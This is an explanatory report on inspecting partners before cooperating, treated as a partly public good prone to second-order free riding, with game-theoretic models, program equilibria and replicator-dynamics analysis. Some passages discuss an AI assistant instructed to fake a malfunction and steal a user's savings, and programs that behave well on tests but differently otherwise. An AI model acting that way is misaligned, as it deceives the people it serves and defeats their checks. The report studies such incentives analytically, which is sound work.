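# Inspecting Opponents as a Public Good and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem

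## What is opponent inspection, and why does it benefit agents that never inspect?

Opponent inspection means spending resources to learn, before acting, whether a partner will cooperate. Examples include a lender looking up an applicant's repayment record, a merchant asking around about a stranger, and a computer program reading another program's source code before agreeing to a trade. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on the choices of others, have been interested in inspection mainly as a way for strangers to cooperate without courts or police to enforce their agreements.

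Inspection also benefits agents that never inspect. When enough agents check their partners and turn cheats away, cheating is no longer worthwhile, so an agent that trusts everybody is fairly safe. But if checking takes resources, each agent then does better to leave it to others, and when too many do so, the cheats can come back. Economists and biologists call this a second-order free-rider problem.

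### A game in which cheating pays

Suppose two agents meet once. Each can cooperate, paying a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, or defect, paying nothing. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each receive 3 and pay 1, for a net gain of 2. Two defectors each get 0. If only one agent cooperates, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

An agent saves c by defecting, whatever its partner does. Two self-interested agents will therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This is the donation game. *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) notes that the condition 0 < c < b makes it essentially the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Models of reputation, such as the one in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), usually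 pick one player as the donor and the other as the recipient. Letting both give at once doubles the payoffs on average but doesn't affect the argument here.

If two agents expect to meet repeatedly, each can answer a defection with a defection, and that prospect can keep both honest. Strangers who won't meet again can't retaliate this way. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing of a partner's past. They proved that in equilibrium every such trader cheats at every opportunity. For strangers to deal honestly, they need some way to find out whom they are dealing with before the deal.

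### Programs that read each other's code

Programs are a simple case of inspection because a program's text determines what it will do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to the other. Each would like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed. Each submits a program to make the choice, and a computer runs both. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A programmer can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

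Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. If the texts are identical, both programs cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the partner's program defects, and the deviator's payoff in the donation game falls from b − c to at most 0. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium: neither player can do better by changing only their own program. The programs meet only once, and no outside authority punishes anyone. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

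Matching texts is a brittle test because two programs that rely on it defect on each other if they differ only in notation, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They also consider CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Neither looks at its partner. Another of their programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it, a property Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable.

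When FairBot meets FairBot, each looks for a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. With a generous enough limit on the length of the proof, they cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this puzzle with such a limit to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and some 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which says that if a formal system can prove the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would cause both to cooperate, and the system can prove this conditional. It can therefore prove that they cooperate, and both programs find the proof.

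Critch and colleagues call their length-limited program "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". They also study its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. The mirror image does worse. Two copies of it with long enough searches defect on each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two designs meet with equal limits, the program that demands proof of cooperation defects, while the mirror image cooperates and loses. To stay safe, an inspector has to require proof that its partner will cooperate.

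FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful, since FairBot could defect and still receive CooperateBot's cooperation, and they design a stricter program that does so. FairBot's more lenient rule is closer to what we expect of an honest trader, who deals fairly with anyone who will do the same, whether or not they check up on others. This report calls an agent that follows FairBot's rule an inspector. It inspects every partner, cooperates with those that would cooperate with it, and defects on the rest. A trusting cooperator, like CooperateBot, cooperates with everyone and never inspects. A defector, like DefectBot, always defects.

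### What an inspection costs

Critch and colleagues' programs look for a proof by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order until one is a valid proof, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A program that happens to try the right proof first finishes in a fraction of a second. Cleverer searches are much faster than trying every string, but someone has to do the work of designing them.

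An agent can also run its partner's program to see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, because each waits for the other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that occasionally just cooperates and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. If each program cooperates outright 1% of the time, the chain is about 100 links long on average. For more elaborate programs of this family, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that the expected running time is infinite when at least two of the programs end the chain with a probability below one half, unless they store and reuse the results of earlier simulations.

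Even a quick check lowers an agent's payoff if the payoff loses value while the agent computes. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, discounts each player's payoff slightly for every step of computation, and suggests a rate of about one part in a trillion per step. At that rate, a check of a hundred billion steps reduces the payoff by roughly a tenth.

Inspection sometimes costs money. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice is deciding whether to hire a company's AI assistant to manage her savings of $100,000. She gains $25,000 if all goes well, but the company could have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and steal everything. For $7,000, more than a quarter of the potential gain, she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment,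 and see what it would do.

Language models may make inspection easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model they tried, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with gibberish. Programs that act partly at random were harder to judge. Inspectors also can't always see the code. Duclaux and colleagues consider partners that can only be queried from outside, and note that a partner that behaves well on every test input can still behave differently on other inputs.

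People and organisations inspect too, mostly by consulting records. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, traders pay a fee each time they ask about a partner's past. Critch and colleagues describe two institutions whose representatives go through each other's policies, culture and personnel before agreeing to work together. In all these cases we can write the cost of a single inspection as a number, k. This is a simplification, because Fortnow's delay costs more when the stakes are higher and k does not. In the model below, we also make the simplifying assumption that an inspection never gives the wrong answer.

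### Public goods and two kinds of free rider

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. According to *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually credit Paul Samuelson with bringing the theory into modern economics. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show, which people can watch from their windows without paying. Even if the show is worth ten dollars to everyone in town, few will pay for something they would see anyway, and the show may never take place.

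A free rider is someone who enjoys such a good and leaves others to provide it. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when three conditions hold: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice hardly influences the others'. Group size matters a lot. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

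In the donation game, a defector is an ordinary free rider, since it takes b from cooperators and never pays c. Some cooperators may also spend effort keeping defectors in check, by punishing them or by finding out who they are. An agent that cooperates but leaves that effort, and its cost k, to others is a second-order free rider. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) applies the term to both punishment and the assessment of reputations. A second-order free rider pays c every time, so its partners have no complaint about it.

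### Who gets what from an inspection

Whether inspection is a public good depends on which of its results one looks at, because a single inspection has several.

Inspection protects the inspector from defectors. Whenever its partner is a defector, the inspector keeps the c it would otherwise have lost. If z is the share of defectors in the population, this saves the inspector an average of cz per encounter. The protection is an entirely private good because it doesn't reduce anyone else's losses.

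The inspector also gets a verdict on this particular partner. If it keeps the verdict private, the next agent to meet the same partner has to repeat the whole check. Sharing would avoid the duplicated work, and a verdict is easy to copy. But once anyone can have the verdict for free, the agent that paid for it is at a disadvantage. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, work this out for a population in which agents help only partners of good reputation, and one assessment system gives every agent the same list of reputations whether or not they contribute to its upkeep. Contributors and non-contributors then behave identically and are treated identically, so the contributors end up poorer by exactly k, the amount each of them contributes.

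Inspection also deters defection by lowering its payoff. A defector that inspectors turn away collects b from fewer partners, and if it collects little enough, it would have done better to cooperate. If it switches to cooperating with everybody, everyone it might have cheated gains, including agents that have never inspected anyone, so inspectors cannot keep the benefit to themselves. One agent's protection also doesn't reduce another's. Deterrence therefore meets both parts of the definition of a public good.

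Milgrom and colleagues made this point about medieval merchants. Their setting is the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where traders who had brought only samples exchanged promises of later delivery, and where a cheat might be gone before anyone noticed. A trader who keeps informed about who deserves punishment, they write, is in effect supplying a public good, because "he deters the traders from cheating against others". They add that the only person who can tell whether a trader has checked is his current partner. No later partner ever learns of the omission, so nobody can hold it against him. (Their solution involves a judge who sells access to records, the law merchant.)

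Deterrence is a public good only because third parties benefit from it. If Alice and the company in Kovařík and colleagues' example dealt with nobody else, only Alice would benefit from any honesty her tests produced. In a large population, almost all of the benefit goes to others.

Inspection is thus only partly a public good, unlike fireworks. Even an agent that cares only about itself will inspect when defectors are common, because the protection alone makes inspecting worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of free riding describes a comparable case, in which someone may hope to enjoy a police force without paying for it, yet would join a local vigilante group if there were no police. In such cases, not contributing is tempting when others contribute, but unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not always the better choice.

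### Three strategies in one population

To see how the private and public parts add up, suppose agents in a large population meet at random in pairs and play the donation game once per meeting. Let x be the share of inspectors, y the share of trusting cooperators and z the share of defectors, so x + y + z = 1. On average, each agent earns the following per meeting.

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
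| Inspector | (x + y)(b − c) − k |
| Trusting cooperator | (x + y)b − c |
| Defector | yb |

An inspector meets a cooperative partner, either another inspector or a trusting cooperator, with probability x + y. They exchange favours, and the inspector nets b − c. It exchanges nothing with a defector. It pays k at every meeting because it can learn a partner's type only by inspecting. A trusting cooperator also receives b from inspectors and other trusting cooperators, but it pays c with every partner, including defectors. A defector receives b only from trusting cooperators, because inspectors detect it and refuse to help, and it never pays anything.

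The trusting cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is xb − c, so defecting has the lower payoff when the share of inspectors, x, exceeds c/b. The defector saves c at every meeting but loses b whenever it meets an inspector. Inspectors must therefore make up more than a third of the population if b = 3 and c = 1, or more than a tenth if the favour is worth ten times its cost. This threshold doesn't depend on the cost of inspecting, k, or on the number of defectors.

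Deterrence is in this sense a threshold good, and a single agent can do very little to bring it about. In a population of 1,000 with b = 3 and c = 1, defecting becomes the worse choice once there are 334 inspectors. Each inspector lowers a defector's expected payoff by about 0.003 per meeting, and its decision to inspect changes which strategy has the higher payoff only if the number of inspectors is right at the threshold. Below the threshold, each extra inspector still narrows the defectors' advantage and so slows their spread.

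Inspectors need a far smaller share of the population to protect themselves. If there are no trusting cooperators, inspectors earn more than defectors once their share exceeds k/(b − c), which is 5% when k = 0.1. They need a third of the population only to protect agents that do not inspect.

The formulas also show that inspection benefits agents that never inspect only after a delay. A trusting cooperator's payoff depends on x + y, the share of agents that cooperate with it, regardless of how many of them inspect. Take a population with 20% defectors. If inspectors and trusting cooperators make up 40% each, a trusting cooperator earns 1.4 and a defector 1.2. If inspectors make up 20% and trusting cooperators 60%, a trusting cooperator still earns 1.4, but a defector earns 1.8. The trusting cooperator's payoff falls only later, when the defectors' higher payoff has drawn more agents into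 defecting. This delay makes the free-riding easy to overlook, because an agent's earnings don't change immediately when others stop inspecting.

Without defectors, each inspector earns 1.9 and each trusting cooperator earns 2.0, so the average payoff falls as the share of inspectors grows. The last column shows what a single defector would earn if it entered the population.

| Share of inspectors | Average payoff | Payoff to a lone defector |
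|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| One third | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| One half | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| All | 1.9 | 0 |

The average payoff is highest when everyone trusts, cooperating without inspecting, but a defector then earns 50% more than anyone else. If everyone inspects, a defector earns nothing, but most of the inspections are unnecessary. Trusting cooperation still beats defection if slightly more than a third of the population inspects, which costs only about 0.03 per agent on average. The inspectors bear all of this cost, at 0.1 each, while the trusting majority is protected for free.

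### How strategies spread

The shares x, y and z have been fixed so far. Modellers usually describe how payoffs change them with replicator dynamics, which *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to papers by Taylor and Jonker and by Zeeman in the late 1970s. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population average. For inspectors this gives dx/dt = x(P − A), where P is the inspectors' payoff and A the average. In the population with 20% inspectors, 60% trusting cooperators and 20% defectors, the average is 1.5. Inspectors earn 1.5, so their share is momentarily constant, while defectors earn 1.8 and grow, and trusting cooperators earn 1.4 and shrink. The same equation can describe biological reproduction, traders copying whoever is doing well, or firms dropping software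 that loses them money.

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the related idea of evolutionary stability in 1972, and a paper he published with George Price a year later made it widely known. A population is evolutionarily stable if no small group playing another strategy can invade it. More exactly, the resident strategy must earn more against itself than any newcomer earns against it, or, if the two tie, it must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. A population of defectors is stable because residents earn 0, while an inspector loses k at each meeting and a trusting cooperator loses c. A population of trusting cooperators is not stable, because a defector earns b where the residents earn b − c. A population of inspectors can resist defectors, which earn 0 there, but not trusting cooperators, which earn the same b − c from every meeting and never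 lose k.

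## Why does checking stop paying when defectors are rare?

Trusting cooperators can invade a population of inspectors only because inspection costs something.

### When inspection is free

Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs compete under replicator dynamics, with payoffs from the donation game (b = 3, c = 1) and no deduction for searching for proofs. The programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, the "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" design described earlier, which treats most of its partners as an inspector would. Every population they sampled, starting from randomly chosen shares of the programs, ended in full cooperation.

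DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor. More often it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a program that cooperates with some partners and defects on others. These three all cooperate with one another, so each earns 2 at every meeting and none outgrows the others. Their final shares depend on the population's starting mix.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium of the eight-program game, and so is a mixture in which two programs both cooperate only 11 times in 18 and earn 1.5 each on average, but no run ended in either. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the exercise with three other sets of programs. Every population reached full cooperation in two of them, and 97.5% did in the third, a set of ten. The results of two match-ups in the original set depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the less convenient answer, 95.9% of populations still reached full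 cooperation.

This works only if DupocBot is present. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the original set, each player submits it with probability at least one in nine. Three of the other programs can invade a population of only CooperateBots, and a fourth can invade a population of only TitForTatBots.

The three-strategy model behaves the same way when k = 0. An inspector saves c whenever it meets a defector and loses k at every meeting, so it earns cz − k more than a trusting cooperator, where z is the share of defectors. When k = 0, this advantage is cz, which is positive as long as any defectors remain. Inspectors therefore increase relative to trusting cooperators until the defectors disappear, after which the shares stay constant. At least a third of the population is still inspecting at that point, because otherwise the defectors would not have disappeared.

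Without defectors, an inspector earns the same as a trusting cooperator minus the cost of inspection, k. If k is greater than zero, inspectors' share of the population shrinks.

### A balance between the three strategies

Inspecting beats trusting only if cz > k, so the share of defectors, z, must exceed k/c. With c = 1 and k = 0.1, that threshold is 10%. Below it, an inspection costs more than the loss it prevents on average.

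Trusting beats defecting only if the share of inspectors, x, exceeds c/b, as the previous section showed. All three strategies therefore earn the same when

- z = k/c,
- x = c/b, and
- y = 1 − k/c − c/b, where y is the share of trusting cooperators.

Such a mixture exists only if y is positive, which requires k to be less than c(b − c)/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, k must be less than two thirds. With k = 0.1, the mixture has 33% inspectors, 57% trusting cooperators and 10% defectors, and every agent earns 1.7 per meeting.

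This is less than the 1.9 that each agent would earn if all of them inspected. Inspection accounts for little of the shortfall, since a third of the agents lose 0.1 each by inspecting, an average of about 0.03 per agent. Most of the loss comes from meetings in which one or both sides fail to cooperate. In general, agents in the mixture earn bk/c less than they would if everyone cooperated without inspecting, while agents in a population made up entirely of inspectors earn only k less.

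### Why the balance does not last

A population that is exactly at this point stays there. To find out what happens to a population close to it, we can look at how the ratios between the shares change. (The analysis of the three-strategy model here is this report's own derivation.) Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. So

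- ln(x/y) changes at the rate cz − k, and
- ln(y/z) changes at the rate bx − c.

Both rates are zero at the rest point. The following matrix shows how each ratio affects them near that point.

| | Effect of a rise in ln(x/y) | Effect of a rise in ln(y/z) |
|---|---|---|
| On the rate of ln(x/y) | −cxz | −cz(x + y) |
| On the rate of ln(y/z) | bx(1 − x) | bxz |

The trace of the matrix, the sum of its top-left and bottom-right entries, is xz(b − c). Its determinant simplifies to bcxyz. Small departures from the rest point die away if the determinant is positive and the trace is negative. Here the determinant is positive, but the trace is also positive because b is greater than c, so every small departure grows. The rest point is unstable for any values of b, c and k that allow it to exist.

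In the example, the trace is 0.067 and the determinant 0.057, which means that the population spirals outwards. Each turn takes about 27 units of time and is about 2.4 times as wide as the turn before. (A unit is the time in which a strategy that earns 1 more than the average grows by a factor of about 2.7.)

The spiral can't settle into a closed loop either. The trace is positive for every mixture of the three strategies, so in a plot of the two logarithms, any patch of populations covers a growing area over time. But populations inside a closed loop could never leave it, so the area they cover would have to stay the same.

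At least one strategy therefore has to disappear from the population. If only inspectors and trusting cooperators are left, the inspectors decline, and once only trusting cooperators are left, any defector can invade. Universal defection is evolutionarily stable, and almost every path leads to it. The one exception is a path that ends in a mixture of 5% inspectors and 95% defectors, and the smallest disturbance pushes a population off that path.

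If k is above c(b − c)/b, there is no rest point to spiral away from, and universal defection still takes over.

### From a safe population to universal defection

The table shows how a population changes over time when b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.1. The population is well protected at the start: half of the agents inspect, almost all the others trust, and one in a million defects.

| Time | Inspectors | Trusting cooperators | Defectors |
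|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | 1 in 4 million |
| 13 | 21% | 79% | about 1 in a million |
| 28 | 6% | 93% | 1.5% |
| 31 | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| 33 | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| 36 | 3% | 5% | 91% |

At first there are more than enough inspectors to make defection unprofitable, so defectors become rare. Inspecting then gains almost nothing, because there is hardly anyone to catch. Trusting cooperators, who don't inspect, earn 0.1 more per meeting, so the ratio of inspectors to trusting cooperators halves about every seven units of time.

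Soon after time 6, the share of inspectors drops below a third. Defecting now yields a higher payoff than trusting, but defectors are so rare that nobody has reason to notice. For the next twenty units of time, the population seems to be doing better than ever. The average payoff rises from 1.95 at the start to 1.99 at around time 25, because fewer and fewer agents give up payoff to inspect.

Inspecting becomes worthwhile again only when defectors exceed 10% of the population, just after time 30. By then, fewer than one agent in twenty inspects. From this point inspectors increase relative to trusting cooperators, but defectors increase relative to both as long as there are plenty of trusting cooperators to exploit. Defectors take more than 27 units of time to reach 1% of the population and about five more to reach half. At time 36, the average payoff is down to about 0.1.

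Once the trusting cooperators are gone, the inspectors can still recover if they make up more than k/(b − c) of the population, which is 5% here. They make up 3%, so they slowly disappear.

If the population starts with one defector in a thousand, the collapse comes earlier, when more inspectors are left. Inspectors still make up about 9% of the population when the defectors take over, so they drive the defectors out and the process begins again on a larger scale. A population may go through this more than once before the inspectors become too few to recover. The longer defectors stay rare, the fewer inspectors there are when they return.

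In a real population of a few thousand agents, a defector share of one in four million means there are no defectors. Inspection would then keep declining until no inspectors were left, and the population would stay peaceful until a defector arrived from outside.

### Cooperators that inspect only when it pays

The inspectors and trusting cooperators above never change their habits, so the population changes only as agents with different habits replace them, which takes time. But people usually take more care when cheats are more common, and a program can do the same. Suppose each cooperator estimates the share of defectors and inspects only if it exceeds k/c.

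When the share of defectors, z, is below k/c, nobody inspects. Defectors then earn c more than cooperators, so z grows. When z is above k/c, everyone inspects. Defectors then earn nothing, while cooperators earn (1 − z)(b − c) − k, which is positive unless almost everyone defects, so z falls. In the example, z settles at k/c = 10% from any starting point below 95%.

At this point cooperators do equally well whether or not they inspect, and they must inspect just often enough that defecting and cooperating give the same payoff. Each cooperator inspects about 37% of its partners, so a third of all agents are inspecting at any moment. These are the proportions of the unstable rest point, and the average payoff is again 1.7, but the adjustment makes this balance stable.

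This works only if cooperators respond to the current number of defectors around them. If they instead shift gradually towards whichever habit has had the higher payoff, as in replicator dynamics, but do so ten times as fast, the population cycles faster, but the trace is still xz(b − c) and the rest point is still unstable. Inspectors still decline while defectors recover, because inspecting has a lower payoff than not inspecting until defectors reach 10%.

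Cooperators that adjust how much they inspect are also hard to displace. Agents that always trust do as well as these cooperators when 10% of the population defects, and worse when more do. If so many agents always trust that the others can't inspect enough to compensate, the share of defectors rises above 10%, and the agents that always trust become less common.

Adjustment does not remove the free-rider problem, though. A population could keep defectors out almost entirely if slightly more than a third of its members always inspected. But any one of these inspectors could then earn more by trusting, so self-interested cooperators stop inspecting as soon as defectors fall below 10%. As a result, defectors permanently make up a tenth of the population.

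The share of defectors, k/c, doesn't depend on b, a defector's gain from a victim. If b rises from 3 to 10, defectors still make up 10% of agents, but the share of agents that need to inspect falls from a third to a tenth. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) comes to the same conclusion about people who pretend to be something they aren't and the targets who may try to detect them. If targets check only some of the time, the rate of pretending depends on how much they care about stopping it and how much payoff they lose by trying to detect it, not on how much the pretenders want to succeed.

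### Frank's honest and dishonest people

The economist Robert Frank introduced a scrutiny cost into a similar model, in Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, to explain how honest people can survive among cheats. A blush may give away a lie, he argued, but in situations that call for trust it can be an advantage to be known as someone who blushes. The calculations below come from a detailed Japanese review of Frank's article by an economist named Uno, 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*. (The title asks whether moral sentiments can overcome the limits of economic preferences.)

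In this model, people are born either honest or dishonest, and they choose between two kinds of joint venture. In the kind that requires trust, two honest partners earn 3 each, two dishonest partners earn 2 each, and when a dishonest person is paired with an honest one, the dishonest partner earns 4 and the honest partner earns 1. In the other kind, each partner can see everything the other does, and everyone earns 2.

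Everyone also gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a facial expression. Signals average 3 for honest people and 2 for dishonest ones, and vary randomly by up to 2 in either direction. Only honest people can have a signal above 4, and about 14% of them do. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, so people end up paired with others whose signals are like their own.

Now suppose it costs 0.25 to read other people's signals. An honest person who reads them and finds a partner who is certainly honest earns 2.75. One who picks a partner at random earns 3 if the partner is honest and 1 if not. If more than 87.5% of people are honest, picking at random earns more on average, so nobody reads the signals. The dishonest then do better than the honest and increase in number. This is the same condition as z = k/c, since the dishonest share at that threshold, 12.5%, is the cost of reading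 signals, 0.25, divided by the 2 that an honest person gains by having an honest partner instead of a cheat.

By 鵜野's approximate calculation, the population settles at about 40% to 50% dishonest, rather than 12.5%. Signals are unreliable, and some cheats look honest enough to fool people who pay attention. In the donation game, inspectors are never wrong, so cheats can gain only from agents that don't inspect.

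Frank's model also differs from the donation game when almost everyone defects. In the donation game, a lone inspector among defectors loses k at every meeting, so universal defection is stable. In Frank's model, a few honest people can invade a dishonest population, because those with the clearest signals find each other and earn 2.75 while everyone else earns 2. This assumes that people can choose their partners. Donation-game agents meet at random, and a rare inspector almost never meets another one.

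In Frank's model, there are more honest people when scrutiny has a cost than when it is free. In the donation game, by contrast, a higher inspection cost k leads to more defectors. 鵜野 explains that the cost in Frank's model makes people more selective. They enter the risky venture only with partners who have higher signals, which excludes more of the dishonest than of the honest. Around the stable mixture, people who don't pay to look choose the safe venture, where nobody can cheat them. An agent that skips inspection in the donation game trusts its partner anyway. So cheats profit from people's unwillingness to look only if those people still trust them.

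Frank's result would fail if cheats could copy honest people's signals perfectly, but he assumes that copying is difficult and that cheats can manage it only in part. Experimental evidence also counts against his explanation. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that people could predict their partners' choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did.

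In a later book, Frank argued that people will put more effort into scrutiny the more they lose by meeting cheats. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that cheats might put more effort into deception the more they gain from it. The first point fits the formula k/c, since a higher c makes cooperators willing to inspect when there are fewer defectors. The second would change the model, because if larger gains led defectors to hide better, k would rise with b, and the share of defectors would then depend on what they stand to gain.

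### Errors and newcomers

So far we have assumed that inspections are always accurate. Suppose instead that an inspector recognises a defector only with probability a, and otherwise cooperates with it by mistake. Each inspection then prevents fewer losses and deters defection less, so both thresholds rise. Inspecting is worthwhile only if defectors make up more than k/(ac) of the population, and defecting becomes disadvantageous only if inspectors make up more than c/(ab). If inspectors catch 80% of defectors, the thresholds are 12.5% and 42%, up from 10% and 33%. The rest point is still unstable.

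Cooperators can also fail to deliver by mistake. If each one fails at random 1% of the time, its partners lose something, but inspection can't prevent the loss because it can't predict which meetings will go wrong. An agent with a bug that always keeps it from delivering, however, is effectively a defector to its partners, and an inspector would detect it. If such lasting faults keep appearing, inspectors will always have something to find.

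Suppose that in each unit of time a small fraction m of the cooperators turn into defectors, because of bugs or because swindlers replace them. Inspecting and trusting still earn the same when z = k/c, so the rest point still has 10% defectors. But the share of inspectors needed to hold defectors at that level rises to (c/b)(1 + m/k). With m = 1%, it rises from 33% to 37% of the population.

More importantly, the rest point becomes stable if the inflow is large enough. The trace of the matrix is now xz(b − c) − m(1 − z)/z, which in the example is negative when m is more than 0.8%. A population near the rest point then spirals inwards instead of outwards and keeps about a third of its members inspecting. In this model, a population with a small, constant inflow of defectors is safer than one that has almost got rid of them, because the inflow keeps defectors from becoming so rare that inspection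 dies out.

A steady inflow of defectors can't rescue a population that has already collapsed, because universal defection remains stable, but an inflow of all three types can. Suppose that in each unit of time a small fraction of agents are replaced by newcomers that are equally likely to be inspectors, trusting cooperators or defectors. If this fraction is more than about 0.4%, enough inspectors accumulate to earn more than defectors, and the population escapes universal defection. Between 0.4% and about 1.6%, it cycles through trust, collapse and recovery. Above 1.6%, it settles into a mixture close to the rest point.

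Researchers have found something similar in games where the same partners meet repeatedly and can answer defection with defection. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), players who remember only the previous round usually reach high levels of cooperation only if b is more than twice c. With an intermediate rate of mutation, which introduces new strategies at random, they do so even when b is barely greater than c. The paper's explanation is that the variety created by mutation makes defection less stable, and that a mixed community of cooperators withstands defectors better than a uniform one.

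## Does cheaper or better inspection solve the problem?

Inspectors disappear because inspection is costly, so an obvious remedy is to make it cheaper. The example of Alice and the AI assistant is useful for seeing what this would do, because it has only two players and Alice can't leave the checking to anyone else.

### A test that Alice sometimes skips

Kovařík and colleagues give the name Bobble to the company that offers the assistant. If Alice hires the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble earn $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 in savings and Bobble gains $150,000, which is her savings plus the profit they would have shared. If she walks away, both get nothing. Without a way to test the assistant, she walks away because Bobble would earn more by stealing than by dealing honestly.

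Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, and Bobble must instruct it without knowing whether she will. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would always steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore act partly at random. The assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise.

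This is an equilibrium only if neither side prefers one of its options to the other.

- If Alice simulates, she earns $25,000 in the 93% of cases where the assistant is honest and pays $7,000 every time, an average of $16,250. If she trusts blindly, she earns the same 93% of $25,000 and loses $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is again $16,250.
- If Bobble cooperates, Alice hires the assistant whether or not she simulates, and Bobble earns $25,000. If it defects, it gets $150,000 with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing, which is also $25,000 on average.

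The 7% is the fee divided by the loss that a simulation can prevent, the same ratio as the defector share k/c in a population. Most attempts fail because Bobble gets the money only when Alice trusts blindly. Bobble succeeds in about one of every 86 meetings.

Alice would do better if she could commit to simulating slightly more than five times in six and Bobble knew about the commitment. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she would earn about $19,200 on average instead of $16,250. But once Bobble always cooperates, each simulation wastes $7,000, and Bobble can't see whether she skips it. So Alice inspects too little even when there is nobody to free-ride on. If Bobble sold the same assistant to thousands of customers, each would also have the free rider's reason to skip the test, since one customer's habits would hardly affect what Bobble stands to gain by stealing.

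### What changes when the fee falls

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, the equilibria change character only at a finite number of breakpoints as the cost of simulation changes. Between two breakpoints, the simulating player's strategy stays the same, and the other player's probabilities change linearly with the cost. Alice and Bobble's game has one breakpoint above zero, at $20,000, and below it the numbers are as follows.

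| Fee | Assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20% | 5 times in 6 | $0 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $700 | 0.7% | 5 times in 6 | $24,125 | $25,000 |
| $70 | 0.07% | 5 times in 6 | $24,913 | $25,000 |

Cutting the simulation fee tenfold cuts Bobble's rate of theft tenfold but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. In equilibrium, Alice simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and the fee doesn't affect that rate because Bobble doesn't pay it. Bobble steals just often enough to make Alice indifferent between simulating and not simulating. Because Alice pays the fee, Bobble steals less often when it falls.

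Alice gets the whole benefit. Bobble earns $25,000 at any fee below $20,000, so within that range it has no reason to make its assistant easier to test.

If simulation were free, Bobble would always cooperate, but making it free is hard, even with a subsidy. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that if the other side pays Alice to run the simulation, she will be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money.

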